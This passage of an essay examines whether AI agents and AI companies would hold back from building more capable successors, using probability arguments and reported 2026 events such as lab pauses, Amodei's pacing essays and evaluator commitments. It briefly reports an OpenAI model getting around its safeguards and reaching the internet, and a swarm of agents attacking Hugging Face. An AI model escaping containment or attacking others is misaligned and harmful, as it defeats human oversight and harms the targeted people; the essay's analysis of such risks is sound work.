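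If each of 100 agents independently has a 99 per cent chance of refraining, the chance that all of them refrain is only 37 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, each agent would have to be about 99.95 per cent reliable. Honest mistakes can also lead one agent to build. Suppose a successor has a 50 per cent chance of being loyal, and the agents' estimates of that chance are scattered around the true figure with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The highest of 100 estimates will be about 88 per cent on average. If agents build only when their estimate is at least 80 per cent, the typical agent will refuse, but the most optimistic one will probably go ahead.

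One reply is that any agent with goals cares whether its successor shares them, so a builder that didn't care would be very unusual. This may be true of the planners that Omohundro and Salib describe, but it describes today's AI agents poorly. These are language models that use tools in a loop to carry out a task. An agent asked to speed up code for AI chips will reorder the operations and test the results, but it is very unlikely to consider whether someone will use the code to train its competitor.

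The selection argument is weaker if one agent can't build a better model alone. Training one takes a great deal of hardware, so an eager agent with a few rented processors may be unable to build anything dangerous. The other 99 might also notice the attempt and block it, but they would need the power to stop others as well as the will to hold back themselves. Collective refusal is therefore most plausible among a few agents that control most of the hardware and can check on one another. At present, companies are closest to that position.

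### The companies decide

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its models, which do not yet design and build their successors by themselves. The company decides whether to train the next model. At present, a model that refused to help could slow the work but not stop it, because its developers could retrain it, use another model or do the work themselves.

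The companies describe their own position much as Conitzer describes his players'. In 2026, many of their leaders and researchers signed a letter that stopped short of calling for a pause but requested tools to control the pace of automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they want the ability to slow down because every company and country faces pressure not to do so alone. The legal website Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

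On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He cited AI's growing role in building AI and an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Agreeing in principle was easy, but in a prisoner's dilemma such statements are weak evidence that the labs will slow down. The pauses themselves are better evidence.

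OpenAI has paused some of its work after incidents. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. OpenAI later said that this pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). These pauses show that a company will stop alone when it sees the danger as immediate and its own, but not that it would stop for a danger that has not yet appeared.

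Anthropic's restraint in November is closer to that case. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company delayed pre-training its next model, the longest and most expensive stage, by at least six weeks, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. If a company produced a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8 per cent, while 60 to 90 days could lengthen it by a third to a half. The actual delay would be smaller, because older models could go on helping. Conitzer's game would predict this gap between what Amodei recommends for everyone and what Anthropic does alone if Anthropic values restraint but doubts that its rivals will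 show it.

Outsiders can't easily check even this much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt from the 14-day rule. Amodei proposes to fix this by placing independent evaluators inside each company with the same access as an employee, which would do for companies roughly what readable code would do for AIs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to do this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise but finds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it offered, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

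Companies also disagree with their critics about how much restraint is needed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that reducing the risks that far would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead over China. A few companies under one government could slow down enough by themselves if Amodei is right, but they probably also need an agreement with China if Lifland is. Neither side can rely on such an agreement without a way to see what the other is building.
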